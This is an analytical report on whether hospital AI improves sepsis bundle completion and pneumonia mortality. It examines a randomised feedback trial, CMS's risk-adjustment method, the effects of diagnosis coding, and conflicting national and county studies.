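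The trial ran from December 2024 to July 2025 in two UCSD emergency departments. The researchers randomly assigned 33 senior physicians to a feedback group and 33 to a control group, and compared the care their patients received. This is called a cluster randomised trial because all of a physician's patients were assigned together, not individually. Physicians in the feedback group got a congratulatory email when they met the measure. When they missed it, they got a summary of the case, the reason it failed and advice on improving the care or the documentation, sometimes followed by a phone call from the head of the hospital's sepsis programme. Physicians in the control group got the same kind of feedback months late, and only for cases in the monthly sample.

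| | Feedback group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 180 | 121 |
| Completed the bundle | 82.9% | 70.1% |
| Missed the fluid step | 3 (1.7%) | 16 (13.2%) |

After adjusting for similarities among patients of the same physician, the researchers estimated an improvement of 13.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 23.4). That is 130 extra completed cases per 1,000, though the true figure could be as low as 25 or as high as 234. An improvement of 13 points is large for this kind of intervention. A meta-analysis that Boussina and colleagues cite found that giving professionals feedback on their performance improves the desired practice by 6.2 points on average.

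Almost all of the improvement came from the fluids step, where the gap between the groups was 11.5 points, nearly as large as the gap in overall completion. Documentation also matters most on this step, because a physician who gives less than 30 mL per kg still passes if the chart explains why, for instance that the patient has heart failure and extra fluid could build up in the lungs. More patients in the feedback group received the full volume, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Many of the additional patients who passed may therefore have received the same treatment, with a better explanation in the chart.

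Hospitals have a financial reason to want those passes anyway, because CMS now counts SEP-1 in a programme that ties their payments to quality scores. A higher score in a national study is therefore weak evidence about patients unless the researchers also look at what staff did, such as how soon they started antibiotics or how much fluid they gave.

The feedback group had no fewer deaths within 30 days or admissions to intensive care, but the trial, with 301 patients in total, was far too small to settle whether feedback reduces either. If 20% of sepsis patients die, roughly the share in the CDC estimates, a trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 18%.

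The study was also limited to two departments in one academic health system and seven months of follow-up. Three physicians in the feedback group and ten in the control group left or had no eligible patients, which contributed to the uneven numbers of patients. Trainees treated many of the patients and worked under physicians from both groups, so lessons could spread to the control group and make the effect look smaller. The sepsis director who phoned physicians was also one of the three experts who decided whether each case passed, and probably knew which group some cases belonged to, which could make the effect look larger.

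The trial tested the AI together with the people who used it. A hospital could in principle give the same feedback by paying more staff to read charts, and physicians would have no reason to respond differently. The AI lowers the cost of providing that feedback. One hospital in an earlier study spent more than 100,000 staff hours a year on quality reporting, so scoring every case by hand is not realistic.

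AI that advises on treatment would be more likely to change care, but the evidence for it is weak so far. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians difficult written cases and asked them to choose fluids and vasopressors. Without AI, the physicians chose a treatment that an expert panel rated as optimal 47.1% of the time. With a single AI recommendation, they did so 56.3% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the AI, the rate would have been 31.8%. They did better than the advice partly because they adjusted bad recommendations instead of accepting or rejecting them outright.

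### Does completing the bundle save lives?

Rhee and colleagues used records of 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 hospitals to check whether deaths changed when CMS introduced SEP-1 in October 2015. Lactate testing increased, but short-term mortality did not improve. A recent systematic review cited by Boussina and colleagues found no moderate- or high-quality evidence that completing SEP-1 improves survival.

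The measure's defenders can cite a large study of Medicare patients in which researchers matched patients who received the full bundle with similar patients who did not. Fewer of those who received it died within 30 days. Critics reply that the two groups may have differed in ways the matching missed. Patients who develop sepsis during a hospital stay, or whose symptoms are unusual, are harder to diagnose on time and may also be more likely to die. If so, patients who received the full bundle would have survived more often partly because their cases were easier.

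Rhee and colleagues avoid much of that problem by comparing periods rather than comparing patients who passed with patients who failed. But their approach has a weakness that favours the defenders, because introducing a measure doesn't ensure that hospitals complete the bundle. If hospitals responded mainly by ordering more lactate tests, mortality might stay flat even if full, prompt treatment saves lives.

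The steps also differ in how much evidence supports them. The evidence is stronger for prompt treatment, since studies link delays in treating sepsis to worse outcomes. Those links are associations too, and hurrying means that some patients who turn out not to have a bacterial infection will receive powerful antibiotics they did not need.

The fixed dose of fluid is the most disputed step. In an African trial, septic patients who received aggressive fluids had worse breathing and higher mortality, although those hospitals were less able to monitor and support patients than US ones. Two trials in better-equipped hospitals, one in intensive care (Meyhoff and others) and one in emergency departments (Shapiro and others), compared restricted with more generous fluids and found similar mortality. Patients generally entered these trials after receiving about 30 mL per kg, so the trials show that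 doctors can hold back on further fluid but don't test whether the first dose helps. Critics still cite them against SEP-1. The later ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 trial gave fluid only to patients whose circulation responded to it. They got less fluid and came off organ support sooner.

SEP-1 partly addresses this criticism by allowing documented exceptions, so a physician with a good reason to give less fluid can do so and still pass. This allowance also means that the step most open to dispute is the one that AI chart review improved most.

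Even if the defenders are right, the effect of workflow AI on sepsis deaths would probably be small. If it led hospitals to complete the bundle for 20 more patients in every 1,000, and completing it lowered a patient's risk of death by five percentage points, there would be one fewer death per 1,000 patients with severe sepsis or septic shock. That would still be worthwhile across a country with this much sepsis, but a single hospital could not detect it in its own figures.

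## Does workflow AI go with fewer pneumonia deaths?

In the analysis of 6,166 hospitals, those with certain workflow AI capabilities had lower 30-day pneumonia mortality. CMS calculates the published rate with a statistical model rather than a plain count of deaths, and the model affects how large the differences between hospitals appear.

### How CMS calculates the rate

The measure covers Medicare patients aged 65 or over who are admitted to the hospital with pneumonia. For most of them, pneumonia is the main diagnosis on the discharge record. CMS also includes patients whose main diagnosis is sepsis, provided they had pneumonia on arrival and the sepsis was not severe. CMS excludes people who were already in hospice care, left against medical advice, or went home alive by the day after admission. If someone has several admissions in a year, CMS picks one at random. CMS has traditionally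 excluded members of Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover about half of beneficiaries, but it has begun adding them to related measures.

A death within the 30 days counts wherever it happens, so a hospital can't improve its rate by sending dying patients home early. If one hospital transfers a patient to another, the outcome counts toward the first hospital's rate. So if a small hospital without AI transfers its sickest patients to a large one whose AI helps save some of them, the small hospital's rate improves.

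CMS then adjusts for how ill the patients were, using a model of each patient's risk:

*log-odds of death = hospital's own term + effects of age, sex and other illnesses*

The data on patients' illnesses comes mostly from insurance claims over the previous year. The model includes no blood pressure, oxygen level or laboratory result from the day of admission, so two 80-year-olds with the same medical history count as equally ill even if one walked in and the other arrived on a ventilator.

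CMS runs the model twice for each hospital. The first run uses the hospital's own term and gives its *predicted* deaths. The second run replaces that term with the average hospital's and gives its *expected* deaths, the number an average hospital would have had with the same patients. Then

*hospital's rate = (predicted deaths / expected deaths) × national rate*

With 20 predicted deaths, 22 expected deaths and an illustrative national rate of 16%, the hospital's rate is 20/22 × 16%, or about 14.5%.

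Predicted deaths differ from actual deaths because the model pulls each hospital's term towards the average, most strongly where there are few patients. It does this because a hospital with 30 pneumonia patients can have an unusually high death rate one year by chance. In a simplified version of the model, if hospitals' true rates vary around 16% with a standard deviation of two percentage points, each hospital's own record gets a weight of about *n* / (*n* + 336), where *n* is its number of patients, and the national average gets the rest.

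| Patients | Deaths | Raw rate | Rate after the pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 20% | 16.3% |
| 300 | 60 | 20% | 17.9% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 19.0% |

On the same assumptions, a hospital with 22 expected deaths would need only about 15 actual ones to end up with 20 predicted.

Pulling small hospitals' published rates toward the average protects them from unfair headlines, but it also hides real differences. If AI lowered the true rate by one percentage point in hospitals with 300 patients each, the published rates would differ by about half a point. A weak link between workflow AI and published pneumonia mortality could therefore reflect a somewhat stronger link with the true rates. The smallest hospitals, which are also the least likely to have AI, will look close to average however good or bad their care is.

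### Deaths per 1,000 admissions

As with sepsis, News-Medical gives no estimate or interval for pneumonia and does not name the capabilities. A gap of 0.3 percentage points would mean three fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions, and a gap of one point would mean ten fewer. One point would also be half the standard deviation in the example above, which would be a large effect for software that schedules shifts.

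Even if AI caused all of such a gap, multiplying it by the number of pneumonia patients in the country would be the wrong way to estimate lives saved. An analysis with one row per hospital usually gives a hospital with 50 patients the same weight as one with 1,000. If AI lowers the death rate by two points in the small hospital and does nothing in the large one, the average fall is one point. Applying that average to all 1,050 patients gives ten or eleven fewer deaths, when the true number is one. The 30-day limit is also a problem, because a patient who dies on day 35 counts as a survivor.

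### Earlier notice

A patient with pneumonia often gets worse over several hours before anyone calls for help. Their breathing speeds up and their oxygen level falls, but a nurse with six other patients may not notice the trend. Software that detects this trend is predictive AI, even if the hospital also uses it for other purposes.

The best evidence that earlier notice saves lives comes from a trial summarised in NEJM Journal Watch. Investigators randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions, to use or not use a warning system based on what nurses write in the record. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. This 42% relative reduction is so large that other hospitals would probably see a smaller one. Systems that rely on vital signs and laboratory tests have had mixed results.

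Workflow AI could be used in the next step, getting help to the bedside. When a conventional alert appears on a screen, someone has to notice it, decide that it is serious and phone the rapid response team. Software can automate the routine task of making the call, but it still needs a predictive model to trigger it.

### Automatic calls at RWJBarnabas Health

The RWJBarnabas Health system mentioned earlier does both jobs. The Epic Deterioration Index recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age, and a score in the highest-risk category triggers the automatic call. Nahass, Hanna and colleagues evaluated the system in NEJM AI. According to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), the study covered 23,132 high-risk adults at 11 hospitals and compared the periods before and after the system started.

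| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Stays with a rapid response call | 25.3% | 37.5% |

The raw death rate fell by 4.5 percentage points, or 45 deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients. The 18% in the headlines is the reduction in the *odds* of death after adjustment for risk. The odds before the change were 0.231/0.769, or 0.30. Lowering them by 18% gives 0.246, which corresponds to a death rate of about 19.8%. The adjusted fall is therefore about 3.3 points, or 33 deaths per 1,000, a relative reduction of about 14%. The other 12 deaths per 1,000 probably reflect differences between the patients in the two periods.

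Even the adjusted figure looks high next to the number of extra calls. Teams responded in 122 more stays per 1,000, so if the extra calls explained the whole improvement, more than one in four of them would have prevented a death, which is hard to believe. Some patients who would have had a call anyway may have benefited from getting it sooner. The hospitals also changed several things at once, and the researchers credit staff education, greater awareness and alerts in the record as well as the automatic notifications. The senior author attributes the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm", so a hospital that bought only the software may not get the same result.

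Other changes between the two periods, such as better staffing or a milder infection season, could also have lowered deaths. A change in who counted as high-risk could have had the same effect. If nurses took vital signs more often once they knew about the score, they would have caught more brief bad readings, which would have pushed more patients into the top category and made the later group less ill on average. Risk adjustment would correct for some of this but probably not all.

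Another problem is that the study counted only deaths in hospital. Rapid response teams often talk with a dying patient's family about whether to continue treatment, and some of those patients then move to a hospice. More calls to these teams could therefore reduce hospital deaths without anyone living longer. The CMS pneumonia measure would be a useful check because it counts deaths after a move to hospice if they occur within 30 days of admission.

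An early article in Becker's Hospital Review, *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, reported a 15% relative reduction in inpatient mortality six months into the rollout. This roughly agrees with the later figure but adds little independent support because it comes from the same programme.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* covers the same score at another academic hospital, and its result seems at first to be the opposite. In four general medicine units in 2021 and 2022, an alert prompted nurses and physicians to confer. The researchers used a regression discontinuity, which compares patients who scored just high enough to trigger the alert with patients who scored just too low. The two groups should be nearly alike, which makes this design stronger than a before-and-after comparison. The alert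 was associated with a 10.4 percentage point lower rate of escalations of care, meaning rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care, and cardiac or respiratory arrests.

Rapid response calls rose at RWJBarnabas and escalations fell in the other study, and both sets of researchers regarded the change as good. The results are compatible because the ward's own doctors and nurses in the second hospital dealt with the problem early, so fewer patients needed outside help, while at RWJBarnabas the outside help was the treatment. The number of rapid response calls is therefore a poor measure of whether an alert works. The second study's main analysis, with 963 patients, was also too small to estimate the effect on deaths precisely.

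Neither study was specifically about pneumonia. As a rough guide, suppose one pneumonia patient in ten reaches the highest-risk category and automatic calls prevent 33 deaths per 1,000 such patients. That would mean about three fewer deaths per 1,000 pneumonia admissions, lowering a hospital's death rate from 16% to 15.7%. Because CMS pulls hospitals' rates towards the average, a hospital with 300 patients would show less than half of that drop.

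It is also unclear whether a hospital with this system would report it in the AHA survey as predictive analytics, the automation of routine tasks, or both. If many hospitals ticked automation, the pneumonia result could partly reflect deterioration alerts counted as workflow AI.

### Nursing time and free beds

Of the ways AI might reduce pneumonia deaths, freeing nurses' time is the one most clearly specific to workflow AI. Older people with pneumonia need a lot of ordinary care, such as help sitting up and walking, oxygen checks, and supervision at meals so they don't inhale their food. A ward with enough nurses can provide more of this care. If software schedules nurses where they are needed or reduces their paperwork, fewer patients might die, even if no model predicts who is at risk.

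Nebraska Medicine, a health system in Omaha, uses workflow AI to find patients who are ready to leave and can wait in a departure lounge. Nurses used to do this by reading through charts, and the AI does it more often, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nebraska Medicine taps AI to unlock capacity, ease strain on nurses*. The article describes freed beds and less administrative work but gives no evidence on patients' health.

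*AI moves beyond revenue cycle* (2026), from the Healthcare Financial Management Association, describes a study elsewhere that measured a small gain in patient flow with a tool that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. Over 11 months and 54,000 visits, the median stay in the emergency department fell by 12 minutes. If every visit were 12 minutes shorter, the department would gain about 32 bed-hours a day, a little more than one extra bed around the clock. That could matter on a crowded night, but 12 minutes is unlikely to change the outcome for one patient with pneumonia. The tool also shows how the categories overlap, since it is a predictive model used for workflow.

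Such tools may not free nurses' time at all. *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine*, an article on nurse staffing and AI, considers the objection that every health technology so far has required more nursing work, because somebody has to operate it, supervise it and document what it did. The article rejects this objection for AI agents because they are built to act alone, but it concedes that most clinical AI in use today is narrow and supervised, and that its argument does not apply to those systems. Hospitals answering a survey in 2024 were mostly describing supervised tools, so the objection still has force for them. Patients are no better off if a tool saves a nurse ten minutes of chart reading but adds ten minutes of checking alerts.

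No study here tests the whole sequence from scheduling software to extra nursing time to fewer pneumonia deaths. A randomised trial supports earlier notice, so predictive AI is the more likely source of any real effect on mortality.

### When pneumonia becomes sepsis

A hospital's pneumonia death rate can also fall without any change in care, because the measure depends on the diagnosis that staff record. Many people with severe pneumonia also meet the definition of sepsis, and when a patient arrives with both, coding rules normally make sepsis the main diagnosis. CMS widened the measure about a decade ago to include many of these patients, after concerns that coding differences were distorting hospitals' rates. The measure still excludes patients coded as having severe sepsis on arrival, who are the most likely to die.

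A hypothetical hospital has 200 pneumonia patients, 32 of whom die. Twenty of the patients have failing organs, and eight of those 20 die. For these 20, the physicians can write either "pneumonia with low blood pressure and kidney injury" or "severe sepsis due to pneumonia", and the coders follow the physicians' wording.

| | The 20 without a severe sepsis code | The 20 with a severe sepsis code |
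|---|---|---|
| Patients in the measure | 200 | 180 |
| Deaths | 32 | 24 |
| Expected deaths | 32 | 27 |
| Hospital's rate, before the pull to the average | 16.0% | 14.2% |

The same people died in both columns. Removing the 20 patients lowers expected deaths by only five, although eight of them died, because the model accounts for their age and medical history but not for how ill they were that day. Wording alone produces a difference of 1.8 points, which could easily be larger than any effect of workflow AI.

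Software can influence the wording. Almost half of hospitals used AI to suggest billing codes in 2025, and severe sepsis generally brings a higher payment than pneumonia, so hospitals have a reason not to overlook it. More thorough coding can also improve a hospital's rate by adding other illnesses to patients' records. If that raised expected deaths from 32 to 34 in the first column, the hospital's rate would fall to 15.1% with no change in deaths. Billing software could therefore make a hospital's pneumonia mortality look better, even though it is unlikely to keep a pneumonia patient alive.

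A sepsis code also makes a case eligible for review under SEP-1, so a change in coding habits can affect both of the patient measures that the national analysis linked with workflow AI. *AI Implementation in U.S. Healthcare and Its Association With Elder Mortality*, a county-level study, links more hospital AI with lower pneumonia mortality but more septic shock, which is consistent with a change in coding. AI is unlikely to cause septic shock, but hospitals that use more of it may recognise or record the condition more often, which would take some of the sickest pneumonia patients out of the pneumonia figures. Researchers could test this by counting deaths among all patients who arrive with pneumonia, including those with severe sepsis. If hospitals with workflow AI still had fewer deaths, coding could not be the main explanation.

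## Do other national studies find the same?

Several other studies have compared hospital AI with results nationwide. Aydin, Agac and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption and Hospital Performance*, related workflow AI to hospitals' workload and spending. Hwang and colleagues, in *The landscape of AI implementation in US hospitals* (Nature Health, 2026), compared hospitals on CMS quality measures. *AI Implementation in U.S. Hospitals*, a preprint (released before journal review), covers many of the same topics. Two studies compare counties instead of hospitals. *AI Implementation in U.S. Healthcare and Its Association With Elder Mortality* examines deaths among older people, and Johnson examines premature death.

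| | AI data and sample | What counted as AI | Outcomes | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aydin and colleagues | 2022 AHA survey, 2,979 hospitals | Average of the five workflow uses | Patient volume, revenue, spending | Bed size only | All five uses v. none: 98% more adjusted admissions, 62% more spending |
| *AI Implementation in U.S. Hospitals* | 2023 AHA data, 3,092 hospitals | "AI implementation" | CMS measures, 2023–2025 | Not stated in abstract | Abstract gives none for quality |
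| Hwang and colleagues | 2023–2024, over 3,500 hospitals | Predictive models | 70 CMS measures, 2022–2025 | Not stated in later review | Better on pneumonia deaths, worse on sepsis care; direction only |
| *Elder Mortality* | AHA data, counties | County's level of hospital AI | Deaths of older people, CMS measures | Not stated in abstract | Fewer deaths; direction only |
| Johnson | 2024 AHA survey, 3,143 counties | AI and robotics, together and by type | Access, premature death, efficiency | Behaviour, environment, policy, social conditions, population, region | Task automation: 933 fewer years of life lost per 100,000 people |

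### Workload and spending

Aydin and colleagues used the five workflow items in the Annual Survey, which the 6,166-hospital analysis very probably also uses. They started with 6,193 hospitals and dropped those with missing AI or financial data. Among the remaining 2,979, the share reporting each use ranged from 19% for staff scheduling to 26% for optimising workflow. A hospital's AI score is the average of its five answers, so a hospital with one use scores 0.2 and a hospital with all five scores 1.

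The researchers modelled the logarithm of each outcome. The coefficient for adjusted admissions, a count that converts outpatient work into an equivalent number of inpatient stays, is 0.682. If the logarithms are natural, as the spread of the data suggests, hospitals with all five uses had 98% more adjusted admissions than hospitals with none (e^0.682 = 1.98), after allowing for bed size. The 95% interval is 75% to 123% more.

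| Outcome | All five uses compared with none |
|---|---|
| Adjusted admissions | +98% |
| Inpatient admissions | +63% |
| Inpatient days | +11% |
| Total spending | +62% |
| Payroll | +54% |

The paper groups the first three under "operational efficiency", but they measure how much work a hospital does, regardless of the resources it uses. The coefficients allow a rough check on efficiency because these equations cover the same hospitals and have the same control. Hospitals with all five uses spent about 18% less per adjusted admission but about 21% more per adjusted patient day, so whether they look more efficient depends on the unit.

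Length of stay explains the contradiction. If admissions are 63% higher and inpatient days only 11% higher, the average stay must be about a third shorter, far more than scheduling software could plausibly achieve. More likely, psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, which admit few patients and keep them for weeks, seldom use AI. The equations don't account for hospital type. The researchers acknowledge that the equations also leave out ownership, staff skills and how ill the patients are.

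None of these outcomes measures patients' health, so the study can't confirm the sepsis or pneumonia results. But it does show how hard it would be to tell which "certain" capabilities matter. The spread of the AI scores implies an average correlation of about 0.55 between the five uses. At that level, nearly two in three hospitals that use AI to schedule staff would also use it to predict staffing needs, compared with one in five hospitals overall. An apparent benefit of scheduling software could easily come from the forecasting software installed alongside it.

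### The conflict over sepsis

Hwang and colleagues conducted the earlier study with the opposite sepsis result. The review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes it as following 70 CMS measures from 2022 to 2025. At hospitals with AI, the review reports "positive trends" in deaths from pneumonia and in hospital-acquired conditions, such as infections that patients catch during their stay. It reports "negative trends" in readmissions and in compliance with the sepsis measure.

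The review gives no estimates, and its wording is slightly ambiguous. "Positive" and "negative" most naturally mean better and worse here. If they meant rising and falling numbers, pneumonia deaths would have risen rather than fallen. Sepsis compliance would be worse on either reading.

The preprint on 3,092 hospitals is probably an earlier version of the published paper. Both cover where hospitals use AI, what drives its use and how it relates to quality, and their data come from overlapping years. Cytel's *What a New Study on AI Adoption in US Hospitals* (2026) gives a larger sample for the published paper, more than 3,500 hospitals from 2023–2024, which would make sense if the team had added another year of data. The preprint and the paper should therefore count as one piece of evidence. Even if they are separate projects, many of the hospitals would be the same.

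The likeliest reason for the conflict is that the two analyses put different hospitals in the AI group. Cytel describes the technology in the Hwang study as predictive models, which nearly half of the hospitals reported. The 6,166-hospital analysis linked better sepsis care to workflow AI. A hypothetical set of 1,000 hospitals shows how both results could be right:

| | Hospitals | Patients who receive the full sepsis bundle |
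|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of AI | 400 | 50% |
| Workflow AI only | 100 | 52% |
| Predictive AI only | 400 | 48% |
| Both | 100 | 50% |

The 200 hospitals with workflow AI average 51%, and the 800 without it average 49%. The 500 with predictive AI average 48.4%, and the 500 without it average 50.4%. Workflow AI is associated with an average two points higher and predictive AI with an average two points lower, in the same hospitals and the same year. In reality, hospitals with one kind of AI more often have the other, which would bring both gaps closer to zero.

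Hospitals with predictive AI could have worse sepsis scores even if the AI harms no one. A hospital that does badly on sepsis has more reason than most to buy a sepsis model. A model may also lead staff to recognise and record less obvious cases, in which the deadlines are harder to meet. If a hospital completes the bundle for 100 of 200 patients, then records 20 more cases and completes it for five of them, its score falls from 50% to 47.7%, although no patient's care got worse. If some of the 20 also have pneumonia, the new code may lower the hospital's pneumonia death rate too. One change in recording could therefore produce both the better pneumonia figures and the worse sepsis figures in the Hwang study. This explanation fits the 6,166-hospital analysis less well, because hospitals there did better on both.

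Differences in the sample could also reverse the result. If the 6,166-hospital analysis counted blank survey answers as "no AI", its comparison group would include many hospitals that never answered. In the earlier hypothetical case, 60% of hospitals have AI, half answer the survey, and those that don't answer complete the bundle two points less often. If AI hospitals were truly one point worse than others, counting blanks as "no AI" would make them appear about 0.9 points better. An analysis of only the hospitals that answered would find the one-point deficit.

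Differences in adjustment could have a similar effect. A study that doesn't adjust for the lower SEP-1 scores of large and teaching hospitals will make AI look worse on sepsis than one that does.

The years differ too, although probably by little. The total of 6,166 hospitals is closest to the 6,173 in the 2024 AHA survey, so the newer analysis may have used answers from that year. CMS first tied payment to SEP-1 scores for 2024 cases, and well-organised hospitals may have improved more than others around then. Another possible difference is that the Hwang study measured change over time, as the word "trends" suggests. If hospitals with AI went from 62% to 64% while the rest went from 55% to 60%, the AI hospitals would have scored higher throughout but improved less. A study of levels and a study of changes would then reach opposite conclusions about which group did better.

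Chance is harder to assess. If AI had no connection with any of 70 measures, about three or four would still have 95% intervals that exclude zero, on average. An isolated bad result for sepsis could be one of those. The small samples and disagreements between reviewers that Boussina and colleagues describe also add random error to SEP-1 scores. But the two analyses probably used many of the same published scores. A hospital with an unlucky sample would have the same low score in both, so random error is less likely to push the two results in opposite directions than if they had used separate datasets.

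The two national results on sepsis conflict, with one in favour of AI and one against it. The most plausible explanations seem to be differences in how the studies defined AI and how they treated blank answers. Researchers could test both explanations with existing data by comparing workflow and predictive AI in one dataset, using the same hospitals, years and controls, and then repeating the comparison without the blank answers.

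### Deaths in counties

The county studies look the most encouraging at first. *AI Implementation in U.S. Healthcare and Its Association With Elder Mortality* links more hospital AI with fewer deaths among older people, both overall and from circulatory and respiratory disease. Counties with more AI also had lower pneumonia and heart failure mortality and fewer readmissions, but they had more high-risk opioid prescribing and more "sepsis shock incidence".

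That last phrase may not mean what it appears to. CMS's public file on timely care reports how often hospitals complete the septic shock steps, not how many septic shock cases they have. If the researchers took their figure from that file, a higher number would mean better care. If they counted cases from another source, it could mean more illness or more thorough recording. Neither figure measures overall SEP-1 completion, so this study doesn't settle the conflict over sepsis.

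The same study also found that counties with more hospital AI had higher vaccination rates among hospital staff. Programs that schedule nurses or predict which patients will deteriorate have no obvious way to raise those rates. The hospitals in those counties may be better run, or their staff may be more willing to be vaccinated. Either difference could also go with fewer deaths, so AI may not explain the study's other results.

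Johnson controlled for many county characteristics and still estimated that residents lost 933 fewer years of life per 100,000 people where hospitals automated routine tasks with AI. This measure, from County Health Rankings, adds up the years lost to deaths before 75, so a death at 60 counts as 15 years. The difference is equivalent to preventing about 62 deaths at age 60 per 100,000 people, and it is more than a tenth of the national figure, which has been around 8,000 years in recent editions. That is too large to be believable as an effect of the software, because overdoses, car crashes and cancers cause many early deaths, and a hospital can do little about most of them by automating routine tasks.

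The estimate for robotics was 470 fewer years. When Johnson combined the technologies into overall scores, robotics was associated with better access to care and better health, while AI was associated with hospital efficiency. In the 6,166-hospital analysis, by contrast, robotics had the narrower links. Johnson also found that unhealthy behaviour had a weaker link with premature death in counties with more AI, and interprets this as the technology acting as a "buffer". An equally plausible explanation is that these counties have more doctors or better emergency services, which reduce the harm from smoking or heavy drinking.

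Even a correct county result need not hold for hospitals or patients. Statisticians call the mistake of assuming that it does the ecological fallacy. Imagine two counties, each with 1,000 older patients:

| | Wealthier county | Poorer county |
|---|---|---|
| Treated at a hospital with AI | 80 of 800 die (10%) | 32 of 200 die (16%) |
| Treated at a hospital without AI | 16 of 200 die (8%) | 112 of 800 die (14%) |
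| All patients | 96 of 1,000 die (9.6%) | 144 of 1,000 die (14.4%) |

The county with more AI has the lower death rate, by 4.8 percentage points. Yet within each county, patients at the hospital with AI were two points more likely to die. The county figures differ because wealthier people tend to be healthier and to live near hospitals that can afford AI. AI still appears to help when the two counties are combined, with 11.2% of patients dying at hospitals with AI and 12.8% at the others. A comparison of hospitals therefore has to allow for local conditions too.

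County figures also include people the technology never reached, such as residents who die without going to hospital. Other residents travel to a hospital in the next county. If they are saved there, their home county's figures improve, even if its own hospitals have no AI.

A study on a different subject shows how easily such links arise. *Association Between Crowdsourced Health Care Facility Ratings and Mortality in US Counties* could include only the 1,301 counties that had health facilities with usable online ratings. Those counties averaged 781 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 853 in the 1,841 counties it left out. Online reviews are not a plausible cause of that difference. The counties with ratings were already better off, with 35.0% of them in the best quarter of their state for social and economic conditions, compared with 17.3% of the others.

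### Which results recur

The most consistent finding is a link between AI and lower pneumonia mortality. It appears in the 6,166-hospital analysis, the review's account of the Hwang study and the county study of older people. These studies defined AI differently, and one compared counties, so the link doesn't seem to depend on a single way of grouping hospitals.

These are not three independent confirmations, though. The Hwang and county studies take their AI data from the AHA and their quality data from CMS, and the 6,166-hospital analysis very probably does too. If hospitals with AI code more of their sickest pneumonia patients as having severe sepsis, every study that uses the CMS pneumonia rate will have the same error. The two county studies also count some of the same deaths, because the CDC data on older people and the County Health Rankings figures both come from death certificates.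 A death at 70, for example, can count in each.

The link between AI and large, busy, expensive hospitals also appears in Aydin and colleagues' data for 2022 and Liu's for 2024. Results for sepsis and readmissions conflict between studies. Readmissions were worse in hospitals with AI according to the review, but lower in counties with more AI. The role of robotics also varies between studies.

Another analysis of the same surveys and scores would add little. A more independent test would measure AI use from software logs and deaths from patients' records. The logs record when a hospital switched a tool on and which wards used it.

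## Could something other than AI explain the results?

Hospitals that buy AI differ from other hospitals in ways besides AI use, and those differences could explain their better results. Software logs would give a better record of which hospitals use AI, but they would not rule out these other explanations. News-Medical's summary of the 6,166-hospital analysis does not list the characteristics the researchers adjusted for, the years of their data or the number of comparisons they made. Other studies and the national files still give a fair idea of how much each explanation could account for.

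### Resources and management

According to the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025), 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. A system can buy software once and use it in dozens of hospitals. It can also share a sepsis specialist or a training course, so if its patients do better, the software is only one possible reason.

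The usual reply is adjustment, and national data allow a good deal of it:

| Characteristic | Where researchers can find it |
|---|---|
| Size, ownership, teaching status, system membership, location | AHA Annual Survey |
| Nurse staffing | AHA Annual Survey |
| Spending and payroll | Federal cost reports |
| Exchange of records with other institutions | AHA IT survey |
| Local deprivation, share of patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) | Files that researchers can merge with the surveys |
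| Strength of the sepsis programme | CDC survey |
| Quality of management, skill of technical staff | No national file |

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* already merges deprivation and Medicaid figures with survey answers, so a study of outcomes could do the same. It should also account for the exchange of records, which Cytel reports was the strongest predictor of AI adoption in the Hwang study. Exchanging records is probably a sign of general digital maturity, and it might help patients directly if doctors see a new patient's history sooner.

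Nurse staffing is harder to adjust for. *Association of Registered Nurse Staffing With Mortality Risk of Medicare Beneficiaries* linked AHA staffing figures with SEP-1 scores and Medicare records at 1,958 hospitals, so a national study can include staffing. But scheduling software might help patients mainly by improving staffing, so adjusting for staffing could hide part of the benefit. Not adjusting for it could make the software look better than it is, because well-staffed hospitals may be more likely to buy the software. Using staffing figures from before the purchase would avoid the problem, since the software could not have changed them.

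A good sepsis programme is a more specific alternative explanation. *CDC's Hospital Sepsis Program Core Elements are associated with improved management* (Prescott, 2025) scored the programmes of 67 Michigan hospitals from 0 to 28 and compared the scores with the care of 35,777 patients. The median score was 21, but for-profit hospitals scored 14.5. Hospitals with stronger programmes completed SEP-1 more often (correlation 0.30) and had lower risk-adjusted mortality (correlation −0.26). The link with mortality remained after adjustment for size, urban location, teaching status, system membership and for-profit status. A national study could therefore adjust for all of those traits and still attribute to AI an improvement that came from a sepsis programme.

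A rough calculation shows how much programme strength could matter. The first public SEP-1 scores had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across hospitals, according to *State-level hospital compliance with and performance in the Centers for Medicaid* (Kempker, Kramer and colleagues, 2019). If the Michigan correlation holds nationally, hospitals with programmes one standard deviation stronger would score about 5.8 points higher on average (0.303 × 19). If hospitals with workflow AI have programmes half a standard deviation stronger than other hospitals do, they would complete the bundle for 2.9 percentage points more of their patients, or 29 more per 1,000, even if the AI did nothing. That is about as large an effect as one could reasonably expect from scheduling software. The Michigan correlation is imprecise because it comes from only 67 hospitals, so the 2.9-point difference could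 be anywhere from about 0.7 to 4.8 points.

Hospitals with AI may well have stronger sepsis programmes. In the CDC survey for 2025, 93% of hospitals had a standard process to screen for sepsis and 82% had a sepsis programme or committee, so hospitals differ little on these two measures. Specialised staffing varies more. Only 36% had a sepsis coordinator, and 32% had continuing support from people trained in data analysis, information technology and quality improvement. Hospitals with such staff are also better placed to install workflow AI.

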